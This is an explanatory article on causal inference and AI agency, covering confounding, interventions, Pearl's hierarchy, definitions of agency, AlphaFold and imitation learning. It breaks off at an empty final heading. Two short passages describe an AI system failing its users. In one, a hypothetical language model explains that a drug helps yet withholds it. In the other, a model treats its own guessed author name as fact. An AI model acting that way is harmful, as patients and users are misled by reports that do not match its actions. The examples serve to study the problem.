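# Grounded intelligent agency: AI agents that act on causal mechanisms

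## Correlation, intervention and causal models

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents choose well because they have learned which things tend to occur together and can use one to predict another. An agent might also choose well because it has a model of what causes what and can use it to work out what its own actions would change. "Grounded intelligent agency", a term with no standard definition, is a name for this causal kind of agency when the agent has inferred its model from evidence. Over the past few decades, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have worked out a precise definition of the underlying distinction between correlation and causation.

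### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital keeps records on a disease with a mild and a severe form. Its doctors give a drug mostly to the patients who look worst.

| | Share of patients | Share whom doctors treat | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In each row, the drug raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points. But four in five treated patients are severe cases, so the treated recover at a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Only one in five untreated patients is a severe case, so the untreated recover at a rate of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72. The drug therefore looks harmful to an agent that sees only who received it and who recovered, and more records of the same kind would make the agent more confident in that wrong conclusion.

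If the hospital gave the drug to everyone, half the patients would still have mild cases and half severe ones, and 70% would recover (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70). If it gave the drug to no one, 60% would recover. An agent that relies on the correlation therefore withholds a drug that helps both groups.

Severity is a *confounder* here, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which severity alone produces the correlation. A doctor gives an expensive treatment to very ill patients and a cheap one to healthier patients, and the two treatments work equally well. The expensive treatment will still be correlated with worse outcomes.

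Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical drug whose takers survive 74% of the time, against 32% for everyone else. Yet only 25% of the population would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if no one did. In the paper's model, the drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors prescribe it mostly on the basis of a symptom that only resistant patients show. The doctors' choices are sensible, but giving the drug to all patients because of the high survival rate among its takers would kill people.

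Both examples depend on the difference between observing a variable and setting it. An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside the system and so cuts it off from its usual causes, whereas observing that the variable has that value leaves those causes in place. If we observe that a patient received the drug, we learn something about how ill the patient was, because the doctors considered this when prescribing. We learn nothing about the illness if we assign the drug ourselves, regardless of the patient's condition. In the drug example, P(recovery | drug) is 0.58 and P(recovery | do(drug)) is 0.70.

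### Graphs, probability tables and equations

A *causal graph* is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. The hospital's graph has arrows from severity to drug, from severity to recovery, and from drug to recovery. Most of a graph's assumptions lie in the arrows it leaves out. Drawing the hospital's graph this way assumes that the drug does not directly affect severity and that no fourth variable influences two of the three. Either assumption about the disease could be wrong.

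A *causal Bayesian network* adds to the graph a probability table for each variable given its direct causes. For the hospital, seven numbers specify these tables: the share of severe cases, the two treatment rates and the four recovery rates. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any combination of severity, treatment and outcome, as it does in an ordinary Bayesian network, which represents only correlations. In a causal Bayesian network, each table is also assumed to describe a *causal mechanism*, the process by which a variable's direct causes determine its value. This process stays the same when other parts of the system are changed. For example, doctors can change their prescribing habits without altering how the drug works in the body.

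From that commitment follows a rule for predicting interventions, the *truncated factorisation* formula:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), with the product over every variable outside X.

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of variable i. The formula holds for outcomes in which X has the value x, and all other outcomes have probability zero. The formula multiplies the tables of all variables except the one that was set.

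In the hospital this removes the doctors' treatment rates. What remains is P(severity) × P(recovery | severity, drug), and adding up over the two kinds of patient gives

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity) = 0.70.

The correlation comes from the same sum, except that the weights are P(severity | drug), the mix of patients the doctors happened to treat, instead of P(severity), the mix in the population. This difference in weights accounts for the whole gap between 0.58 and 0.70.

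A *structural causal model* (SCM) replaces each table with an equation, vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), in which the variable vᵢ depends on its direct causes paᵢ and on a noise term uᵢ that stands for everything the model leaves out, such as a patient's constitution. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant. Because the noise term is specific to the individual case, an SCM can also be used to reason about what would have happened to a particular patient under another treatment, which a table of averages does not allow.

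### Three levels of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

At the level of *association*, one asks how likely a patient who got the drug is to recover. At the level of *intervention*, one asks how many patients would recover if all of them got it. At the level of the *counterfactual*, one asks whether the drug would have saved a particular severely ill patient who went untreated and did not recover. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

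The tables don't contain enough information to answer the third question. Two different SCMs can reproduce the hospital's recovery rates for severe cases exactly, 0.4 without the drug and 0.5 with it. Both give every severe patient a noise value u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in both she recovers without the drug if u is below 0.4. With the drug, she recovers in the first SCM if u is below 0.5, and in the second if u is 0.5 or more. The standard procedure, as Kaddour and colleagues set it out, starts by inferring the noise from what happened. The patient was untreated and did not recover, so her u is at least 0.4. The next step changes the equation for the drug so that she gets it, and the last computes the outcome with her noise held fixed. Her chance of recovery is one in six under the first SCM and five in six under the second.

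In one of the two models, the drug saves 10% of severely ill patients and harms nobody. In the other, it saves 50% of them but prevents recovery in another 40% who would have recovered without it. No ordinary trial can distinguish the two models, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

Experiments can now measure some quantities at this third level. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) studies those that an experiment can measure by first recording what would naturally have happened and then randomising. The hospital could record which patients the doctors meant to treat, then flip a coin to decide who gets the drug. It would find that the patients the doctors meant to treat recover at a rate of 0.58 with the drug and 0.48 without it, so the drug still helps them. The experiment still could not show how the same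 patient would fare both with and without the drug. An agent deciding what to do next mostly needs the second level.

### Why observation leaves the answer open

In general, even a very clever learner cannot get from the first level to the second with observations alone. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which states that for almost any SCM, complete knowledge of its answers at one level leaves some answers at the next level undetermined. "Almost" means that the exceptions have probability zero if one draws models at random from any smooth distribution. Between observation and intervention there are no exceptions. For every SCM, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but gives a different effect for at least one intervention.

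The proof builds the rival model with a hidden variable. In this model, an unrecorded factor jointly determines each patient's severity, prescription and outcome, in the proportions the hospital sees, and the drug does nothing. The records would be identical, but the recovery rate would stay at its overall average of 0.65 whether the hospital gave the drug to everyone or to no one.

The difficulty arises even without hidden variables. Suppose people who drink coffee often sleep badly and often have headaches, but among people who slept equally well, coffee drinkers have no more headaches than others. This pattern fits a *chain*, coffee → poor sleep → headache. It also fits a *fork*, coffee ← poor sleep → headache, in which poor sleep leads people to drink coffee and also gives them headaches.

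In a hypothetical population, half of people drink coffee, 80% of drinkers and 20% of non-drinkers sleep badly, and headaches follow 60% of bad nights and 10% of good ones. These figures fit a chain in which coffee causes bad sleep, which causes headaches. They fit equally well with a fork in which bad sleep causes both coffee drinking and headaches; by Bayes' rule, 80% of bad sleepers and 20% of good sleepers drink coffee. Both models imply the same observable frequencies, but they predict different results from an intervention. If the chain is right, making everyone drink coffee gives half of them a headache, and banning coffee lowers the figure to 20%. Under the fork, 35% get a headache in either case.

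Causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences, as these two do, are *Markov equivalent*, and tests of such independences on observational data cannot tell them apart. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, whatever the direction, and have the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. If coffee and headaches each independently ruined sleep, for example, the two arrows would meet at sleep, and coffee and headaches would be uncorrelated in the population at large. The data rule that graph out but are consistent with both the chain and the fork.

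Observation alone can leave a huge number of causal structures possible. A small case of a construction in *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) is equivalent to a master switch, ten relays that copy it, and ten lamps. Each lamp is wired to some of the relays and lights only if the master switch and all of its own relays are on. In normal running, all 21 parts are on together or off together, whatever the wiring, so a learner who only watches can do no better than guess among the 2¹⁰⁰ possible wirings. Forcing a relay off shows which lamps depend on it, because those lamps always stay dark while the rest still light half the time. Ten such experiments, one for each relay, reveal the entire wiring.

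### What can settle it

The direct remedy is to intervene. A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance instead of by the doctors' judgement, so treatment no longer depends on how ill patients are, and the remaining correlation between drug and outcome reflects the drug's effect. Lange and Kording (2025) point out in *Causality in the human niche* that much research on causal learning tries to infer causes from passive data, which is harder than intervening and often unnecessary for an agent that can intervene. They also note that students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, and that more data of this kind will not show whether studying less would help. Answering that question takes different data or outside knowledge. However, some experiments are expensive, and some should not be run because they would be unethical.

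The other remedy is to make assumptions, as every approach to causal inference does. *Causal Inference* (2025), which compares three rival frameworks, starts from the premise that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. If one knows the causal graph and there are no hidden common causes, the truncated factorisation formula gives the effect of any intervention from observations, provided the relevant combinations of values occur in the data. If the hospital's doctors had treated every severe patient, for example, its records would contain no untreated severe cases for comparison.

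Pearl notes that a graph with the same shape as the hospital's has no testable implications. It links every pair of variables, so it rules out no pattern in the data. The 0.70 figure therefore depends on an assumption the data cannot test, that severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery.

A learner that does not know the graph can assume *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data results from the causal structure, not from a numerical coincidence. This narrows the candidates to a set of Markov equivalent graphs. Time order, expert knowledge or a few experiments may then orient the remaining arrows. For example, if the coffee came after the bad night, the chain is ruled out. The usual defence of faithfulness is that it fails only when influences cancel exactly. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) distinguishes this kind of defence, in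 which an assumption is justified because it excludes only a negligible share of the possible models, from defences based on knowledge of the subject.

Hidden confounders are the hardest obstacle because, even with a correct graph, observations may not determine the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues give two SCMs with the same graph, in which X affects Y and an unrecorded variable affects both. The two models produce identical observations, but forcing X to 1 makes Y = 1 with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. For some other graphs with hidden confounders, the effect can still be computed. Pearl's *do-calculus*, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·), can be used to derive a formula for the effect whenever one exists. More generally, Beretta (2026) writes in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that each higher level requires stronger assumptions,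 many of them not directly testable.

### Policies, regret and distribution shift

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Its *regret* is the difference in expected reward between the best possible policy and its own. Suppose the reward is the share of patients who recover. The agent that trusted the correlation never gives the drug, which achieves 0.60. The best policy achieves 0.70, so the agent's regret is 0.10.

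A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it acts in. Suppose the hospital starts to allocate the drug by lottery. The recovery rate rises from 0.58 to 0.70 among treated patients and falls from 0.72 to 0.60 among untreated patients, so the correlation changes sign, although only the mechanism that assigns treatment has changed. If instead a new strain makes 90% of cases severe, only the severity table changes. With that one number updated, a causal model predicts a recovery rate of 0.54 if everyone gets the drug and 0.44 if no one does.

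Researchers often model a shift as an intervention because many changes in the world alter one or a few mechanisms and leave the others alone, as an intervention does. This only requires extending interventions so that they can replace one table with another instead of fixing a single value. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, count among such shifts the movement of objects in an image, noise added to inputs, and new starting conditions in a task. Some shifts fit this model badly, and Richens and Everitt list selection effects and shifts that introduce new variables as exceptions. A selection effect occurs, for example, if the hospital starts keeping records only for patients who return for a check-up. The data then change, although nothing about the disease or the drug has.

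Deploying the agent can also cause a shift, because once it takes over prescribing from the doctors, the mechanism that produced its training data no longer operates.

### Pearl's claim about human-level AI

In the 2018 paper, Pearl concluded from the hierarchy that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines", meaning systems that fit patterns in data without representing the process behind them. He argued that machine learning at the time worked almost entirely at the first level, association, and so could not answer questions such as what would happen if cigarettes were banned. A better training objective would not change this, because a system that optimises a property of the observed data alone stays at the first level, however sophisticated the property is.

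The mathematics of the causal hierarchy is secure, but its application to machines can be disputed. The hierarchy limits what follows from a given kind of information, but it does not limit any type of program. A system that learns by acting receives information of the second level, intervention, so Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, at that level. Pearl himself accepts that children learn the effects of actions through play and that AI planners learn them by trying out actions. His claim therefore applies most strongly to systems that receive only passive observations.

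The theorem also does not show that a competent agent needs a causal model. It guarantees that observation leaves *some* interventional question open, but an agent may never need the answer to that question. Richens and Everitt raise a related doubt. Agents that do not explicitly learn or reason with causal models already adapt to a wide range of tasks, so other built-in tendencies of learning systems may be enough. Pearl's claim is thus a hypothesis about what capable agents need. Testing it means finding out whether an agent could keep its regret low across many shifts without a causal model, which Richens and Everitt's own theorem rules out for a broad class of shifts.

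## What it means for an agent to act on causal mechanisms

Grounded intelligent agency has no standard definition, but a workable one has four conditions:

1. The agent represents causal mechanisms, and not only correlations or the average payoff of each action.
2. It inferred those mechanisms from evidence.
3. Its choices depend on that representation, so that a different representation would have led to different choices.
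4. When a mechanism changes and the agent gets evidence of the change, its choices change in a way that still serves its goal.

The representation can be rough. A doctor who knows that a drug thins the blood, but not the chemistry behind it, still acts on a mechanism. The evidence can be an experiment, records or testimony.

Any of the four conditions can fail while the other three hold. The hospital drug discussed earlier helps patients, although those who get it do worse on average. Suppose an agent occasionally picks a treatment at random, keeps a running average of recoveries with and without the drug, and otherwise prescribes whichever option has the higher average. If a new strain makes the drug harmful, the drug's average falls and the agent stops prescribing it. This agent learns from evidence, acts on what it has learned and adapts. But it does not represent mechanisms, because it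 stores only the two averages and not how illness, drug and recovery affect one another. Lange and Kording cite this kind of learning, called model-free reinforcement learning, as an example of adaptive behaviour without an explicit internal model. A run of patients must do badly before the agent switches, whereas an agent with a model could switch after reading a laboratory report on the strain.

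The second condition fails if engineers write the hospital's causal graph and probability tables into a program. The program can compute the best treatment and recompute it whenever a doctor enters a new figure, but it has inferred nothing about the disease.

A hypothetical system with two parts illustrates the third condition. One part infers a correct causal model and uses it to write explanations for the staff, while the other tracks running averages and picks the treatments. Deleting the causal model would end the explanations without changing which treatments are picked.

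An agent can also infer the right model, work out the best treatment from it and then stop updating. Such an agent meets the first three conditions but will keep prescribing the drug after the new strain has made it harmful.

The fourth condition also means that an agent's choices should stay the same when a change does not alter the effects of its actions. Allocating the drug by lottery reverses its correlation with recovery but not its effect, so an agent that follows the correlation will switch from withholding the drug to giving it. Its patients benefit, but only because the hospital changed how it allocates the drug, and the agent would switch back if doctors chose whom to treat again.

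### Symbols that refer to things

"Grounding" already had another meaning in debates about AI. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning for the system itself, and not only for the people interpreting them. This question is known as the *symbol grounding problem*. A system that defines each symbol through other symbols is like a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, which never connects any word to the thing it stands for. Solving the problem would mean tying symbols to things in the world.

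Bakshi (2026) argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that a system could ground every symbol perfectly and still lack causal knowledge, because it might model only what occurs together. Suppose an agent has flawless sensors for who takes the hospital's drug and who recovers. Its symbols refer to real pills and patients, but it would still learn from the doctors' prescriptions that treated patients do worse, and it would withhold the drug. Bakshi adds that one can also impose causal structure on ungrounded variables. For example, a student can work out the effect of do(X = 1) in a textbook graph whose letters stand for nothing.

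Other researchers make causation part of grounding itself. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define grounding as assigning "consistent, causal values" to symbols, based on things outside the symbols. The agent does not need a body, because the outside reality can be digital. They imagine a language model with tools that has to earn a sum of money online. It tries selling code fixes, data processing and small programs, then compares the returns and does more of what pays. The internet constrains this agent's plans much as the physical world would.

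The two positions are closer than their definitions suggest. Ma and Narayanan hold that a system can predict even something as complex as language without grounding, but that it comes to understand causality by acting and seeing what changes. They would probably deny that the symbols in Bakshi's system are fully grounded. But both papers imply that a system that only watches and predicts can lack causal understanding, so much of the disagreement is over the word "grounded". Whether an agent has to act to learn causes is an empirical question, and the four conditions leave it open because they require only evidence.

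### Predicting the outcome of every decision

A third use of the word is more exact. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, call an AI grounded in a domain if its internal model predicts the true distribution of outcomes for every decision available to it. In symbols, with D for the decision, V for all the variables and a hat for the AI's own model, this means

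P̂(V | do(D = d)) = P(V | do(D = d)) for every decision d.

An agent that mistakes correlations in the hospital's data for causal effects fails this test, because it underestimates how many patients would recover if everyone took the drug. An AI that has learned by trial and error in a domain could plausibly pass it in that domain.

Passing is still weaker than knowing the mechanisms, as an example from the paper shows. A medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to make an outcome Y as high as possible on average. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. A further variable, Z, describes their blood pressure, and Z = 1 occurs naturally in two of the five types. Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models of this situation. The models give identical results for both treatments, but they come apart if patients also take a second drug that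 fixes Z at 1 for everyone. Working through the equations gives these averages for Y:

| | Treatment 0, Z left alone | Treatment 1, Z left alone | Treatment 0, Z fixed at 1 | Treatment 1, Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rival model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The models disagree only about the three types of patient who never have Z = 1 naturally. In the true model, once Z is fixed, treatment 0 works for none of them and treatment 1 works for two. In the rival model, treatment 0 works for all three and treatment 1 for none. However often the AI tries the two treatments, it will see no evidence that favours one model over the other.

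An AI with the rival model therefore counts as grounded, even though it would switch to treatment 0 when the second drug arrives and its patients would average 0.2 instead of 0.8. The definition from Bellot and colleagues covers interventions on only one variable, the AI's own decision, whereas knowing the mechanism behind Y also means knowing what happens when something else sets Z. They use this gap to derive limits on how well an observer can predict an agent in new conditions. They treat the internal model as a mathematical description that fits the AI's behaviour and make no claim about what is physically inside the system, so their definition alone does not establish that an AI represents anything, which the first of the four conditions requires.

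### Systems that would have acted differently

The fourth condition resembles an existing account of what makes something an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would choose another price if its customers reacted differently to prices. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

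Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30.

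An ordinary causal graph runs from the mouse's decision to its position, then to whether it gets the cheese. A *mechanised causal graph* adds a node for the mechanism behind each variable. Here the added nodes are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the usual location of the cheese. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first would change the second.

If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will begin to go left. If the experimenter instead leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so slick that the mouse slips three times in four, the mouse does best to aim left to end up on the right. The graph therefore has arrows from the cheese's location and from the chance of slipping to the decision rule. Slipping and finding cheese happen after the decision, but these arrows run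 in the opposite direction because the mouse chooses its action for its consequences. If the experimenter moves the cheese on a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, the rule stays the same because the mouse has had no chance to respond.

Further experiments can reveal what the mouse wants. If the experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, because it cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues developed an algorithm that uses tests like this to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that it is correct under several assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally. The algorithm can fail when these assumptions don't hold. For example, it merges a human and a robot that share a goal into a single agent.

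The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In a graph that leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position looks like its goal.

This account gives a precise test for the fourth condition but is little help with the first. The hospital agent with two running averages would pass the test, since it stops prescribing the drug once the drug does harm. It may not pass for a wide enough range of changes, and Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to agents that do.

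### Which actions count as interventions

Kenton and colleagues assume that the modeller has a clear procedure for measuring and setting every variable. This seems harmless in the hospital example, because everyone knows what it means to give a patient a drug. But a robot has only camera images and motor commands. In *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, Cohen (2022) asks which of a robot's behaviours, or which physical changes in general, count as interventions on which variables.

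Cohen defines a mechanism as a predictor that stays valid under many other actions. The running example is a robot arm that arranges dominoes, pushes one and waits for the rest to fall. In a row of dominoes, the link between neighbours is a mechanism because the robot can predict whether the fifth will fall from whether the fourth does, even if it first removes the second, adds more at the far end or pushes a different one near the start. The robot could also predict the fifth domino from the first, but that prediction fails if it removes the third, so the link between distant dominoes is not a mechanism.

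An action is a *surgical* intervention if it replaces exactly one mechanism. In a row of dominoes, a barrier between the fourth and fifth keeps the fifth upright whatever the fourth does, and leaves every other link unchanged. A clumsy arm that shifts three dominoes while placing the barrier intervenes on more than one variable, so its action is not surgical. A single causal graph cannot describe even this simple world, because pushing the row from the other end reverses the arrows.

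The problem also exists in medicine. Cohen gives the example of total cholesterol, where the effect of changing the total depends on the levels of its two components, HDL and LDL. Proposing to set total cholesterol to a certain value therefore does not describe a definite intervention.

An agent can also be active without intervening on the thing it studies. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes laboratory actions that change a sample from those that change only where, when or how a robot measures it. Moving a microscope covers more of the sample but does not by itself show what causes what. Heating the sample might reveal a causal effect if the experiment includes suitable controls and measurements.

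An agent in an unfamiliar environment therefore has to find variables worth modelling and learn how to set them before it can represent a mechanism. Cohen gives definitions but no method for doing this, and notes that a system may have no set of variables that usefully fits a structural causal model.

### A thermostat, a lookup table and an unused explanation

A thermostat turns on the heater when the room gets cold. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep turning it on and make the room colder. The thermostat has inferred nothing and does not adapt, so it is not a grounded agent.

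Researchers disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent at all. Kenton and colleagues argue that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is, because designers who knew about the rewired heater would have built the thermostat differently. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, since it no longer changes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, treat agency as a matter of degree, with a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. They also point out that people can teach language models new things in the prompt, so a model can adapt its behaviour even though its weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same.

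A lookup table that acts perfectly is a harder case. For the mouse's problem, the table needs four rows, each giving the best move for one combination of where the cheese usually is and whether the ice usually makes the mouse slip. With accurate readings of the cheese and the ice, it gives the right move in every version of the task. Such a table soon becomes impractical as the number of readings grows, since twenty yes-or-no readings require 1,048,576 rows, but the difficulty in principle remains.

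The table's behaviour satisfies the fourth condition, but it is less clear whether the table represents mechanisms. It contains only moves, with no description of ice or cheese. But an observer could work out from the pattern of moves which facts matter and how they combine, and there is a serious argument that any policy that adapts well enough must encode a causal model. Kenton and colleagues' test does not settle the question, because the result depends on how one draws the graph. The table follows one fixed rule if the readings are treated as ordinary inputs, but the rule changes with the readings if they are treated as part of whatever sets it.

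The second condition gives a clearer answer for many such tables. If an engineer filled in the rows, the table inferred nothing, so it is not a grounded agent even if it acts well. If a learning process filled them in from experience, the table and that process together are the better candidate for a grounded agent.

Suppose a language model reads the hospital's records and correctly explains that severity creates the misleading correlation and that the drug helps. The hospital then lets the model prescribe, but the model withholds the drug. If the explanation doesn't influence the prescriptions, the third condition fails, and improving the explanation would not fix that.

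A single mismatch between words and actions does not prove this. The model may have a different goal, such as matching what the doctors prescribed in the past, and may be using its causal knowledge to pursue it. Or it may have repeated a familiar point about confounding without inferring anything about this drug, in which case the second condition fails instead. A more informative experiment would change the model's information about the mechanism. For instance, the hospital could tell it that a new trial found the drug harmful in mild cases, then check whether it changes its prescriptions for those patients only.

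### AlphaFold and the folding of proteins

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It is not an agent, because it does not choose actions in pursuit of a goal. It is still a useful case for the first condition because its predictions are so accurate that one might assume it has learned how proteins fold.

*Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (Griffié, Shashkova et al., 2026) argues that predicting structures does not solve the folding problem. A predicted structure is the endpoint of folding under idealised conditions. It leaves out the path the chain takes, how fast it folds and how a mutation can make it misfold. Early evidence suggested that AlphaFold had not learned much about the path. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) compared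 experimental data with folding pathways generated by AlphaFold 2 and seven other methods. The pathways contained some information about real folding, but they predicted it less well than a trivial classifier using features such as chain length.

Later studies changed the inputs to see whether the predictions would change in the right way. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how small molecules attach to proteins. In one test, they took an enzyme that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced every amino acid at the binding site with glycine. This removed the side chains that hold ATP in place, but AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put ATP in the same pocket, in much the same position. The researchers then disrupted the binding sites of 285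 complexes in three ways. With each method, AlphaFold 3 kept the same predicted arrangement for more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly. The model did respond in another test, gradually moving a sugar out of its pocket as the researchers modified the sugar step by step to fit less well.

Predictions of whole structures also change surprisingly little when the sequence is mutated. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) tested deliberately disruptive mutations in 200 proteins. With 40% of the amino acids changed, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average. It also responded little to mutations in 15 proteins that experiments have shown to switch folds. Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction with the model's own earlier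 prediction, not with the measured structure of the mutant, so the size of the error is unknown for most of the proteins. The fold-switching proteins are stronger evidence because their real behaviour is known.

However, there is evidence that AlphaFold may have learned some of the physics of protein folding. In a living cell, the laws of physics make a protein settle into a low-energy shape. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, argue that AlphaFold has learned to approximate this energy. On their account, it uses data on related proteins to find roughly the right region among all possible shapes, and it can use the learned energy to rank candidate structures by quality. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* supports a more limited claim, that the learned energy probably resembles the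 real energy only near its lowest points.

That version could reconcile much of the evidence. A system accurate near the final shape would recognise good structures but could be wrong about how a chain reaches that shape or what happens after a drastic mutation. The studies also tested different systems, since the 2022 work predates AlphaFold 3.

A newer result suggests that AlphaFold 2 has learned more than proteins' final shapes. In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) gradually weakened and smoothed the model's weights and observed how its predicted structures fell apart. The contacts that hold the protein ubiquitin together broke in the order known from folding experiments. For KaiB, a protein with two known folds, the method did not recover the alternative fold.

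Part of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that AlphaFold 2 is a "better-reduced" description of folding than the best physical theories. Simulating the physics remains infeasible for proteins longer than about 50 amino acids, whereas AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure in seconds or minutes. If an explanation is an economical description that gives the right answers, there is a strong case that AlphaFold provides one. A description of a causal mechanism must also give the right answer after somebody changes part of the system. The mutation experiments are the closest test of that so far, and they suggest that AlphaFold 3 represents the mechanisms of folding and binding incompletely at best.

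## How agents that copy correlations go wrong

If an agent copies an expert who knows what actions cause, it can choose good actions without working out their effects itself. In *imitation learning*, a model trains on recordings of an expert until it can predict what the expert will do next, then carries out its predictions. Engineers train many robots this way, and the first stage of training a language model is similar, with human writers as the experts.

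An agent that copies correlations can predict an expert's actions almost perfectly and still fail, because it draws wrong conclusions from its own actions or responds to the wrong inputs.

### The prize and the frog

*Self-delusion* is the error an agent makes when it treats its own action as evidence about hidden facts that did not influence that action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model observes many rounds, but it sees only which box the expert opens and what is inside.

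The prize is in box θ, and the player opens box a. The expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize, so the model learns P(a = 1) = 1/2 and P(prize | a) = 1. Both probabilities are correct, and no model without access to θ could predict the expert better.

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It does not know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random from P(a). Suppose it picks box 1 and updates on that choice as it would if the expert had made it. Bayes' rule gives

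P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

Before the box is opened, the model assigns probability 1 to the prize being inside, and it would have assigned the same probability to box 2.

The expert's choice reveals the prize's location because the location determined the choice. The model's random pick reveals nothing. Treating the pick as an intervention removes the arrow from θ to a, so the probability of the prize being in either box stays at 1/2:

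P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

This is the same formula that gave the true effect of the hospital's drug, with the prize's location in place of severity.

A language model can make this mistake with its own words. In an example from *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), someone asks a model about a research paper, and the model, which has no information about the author, guesses "Maxwell". The model learned from text by people who usually knew the authors they named, so it may then treat its own guess as fact and build on the mistake.

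### When losing makes the agent more confident

Bad results can fail to correct a deluded agent, as a second example from Ortega and colleagues shows. A slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator knows all these numbers but not which arm is best.

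Suppose the imitator treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them. The expert would pull an arm six times as often if it were the best, so the imitator takes each pull as evidence of 6 to 1 for that arm over any other. The lack of a payout is evidence of only 3 to 1 against the arm, so a losing pull favours the arm by 2 to 1 overall. If each arm starts with a 20% probability of being the best, one losing pull *raises* that arm's probability to 33%. An agent that treats the pull as an intervention would lower it to about 8%.

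Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. Of the three imitators that learned from their own pulls, one chose the same wrong arm 19 times and won only 5 times, another settled mostly on a different wrong arm, and the third found the best one. All three that treated their pulls as interventions ended up mostly on the best arm. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why the bad ones went wrong.

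### Why the remedy needs a causal graph

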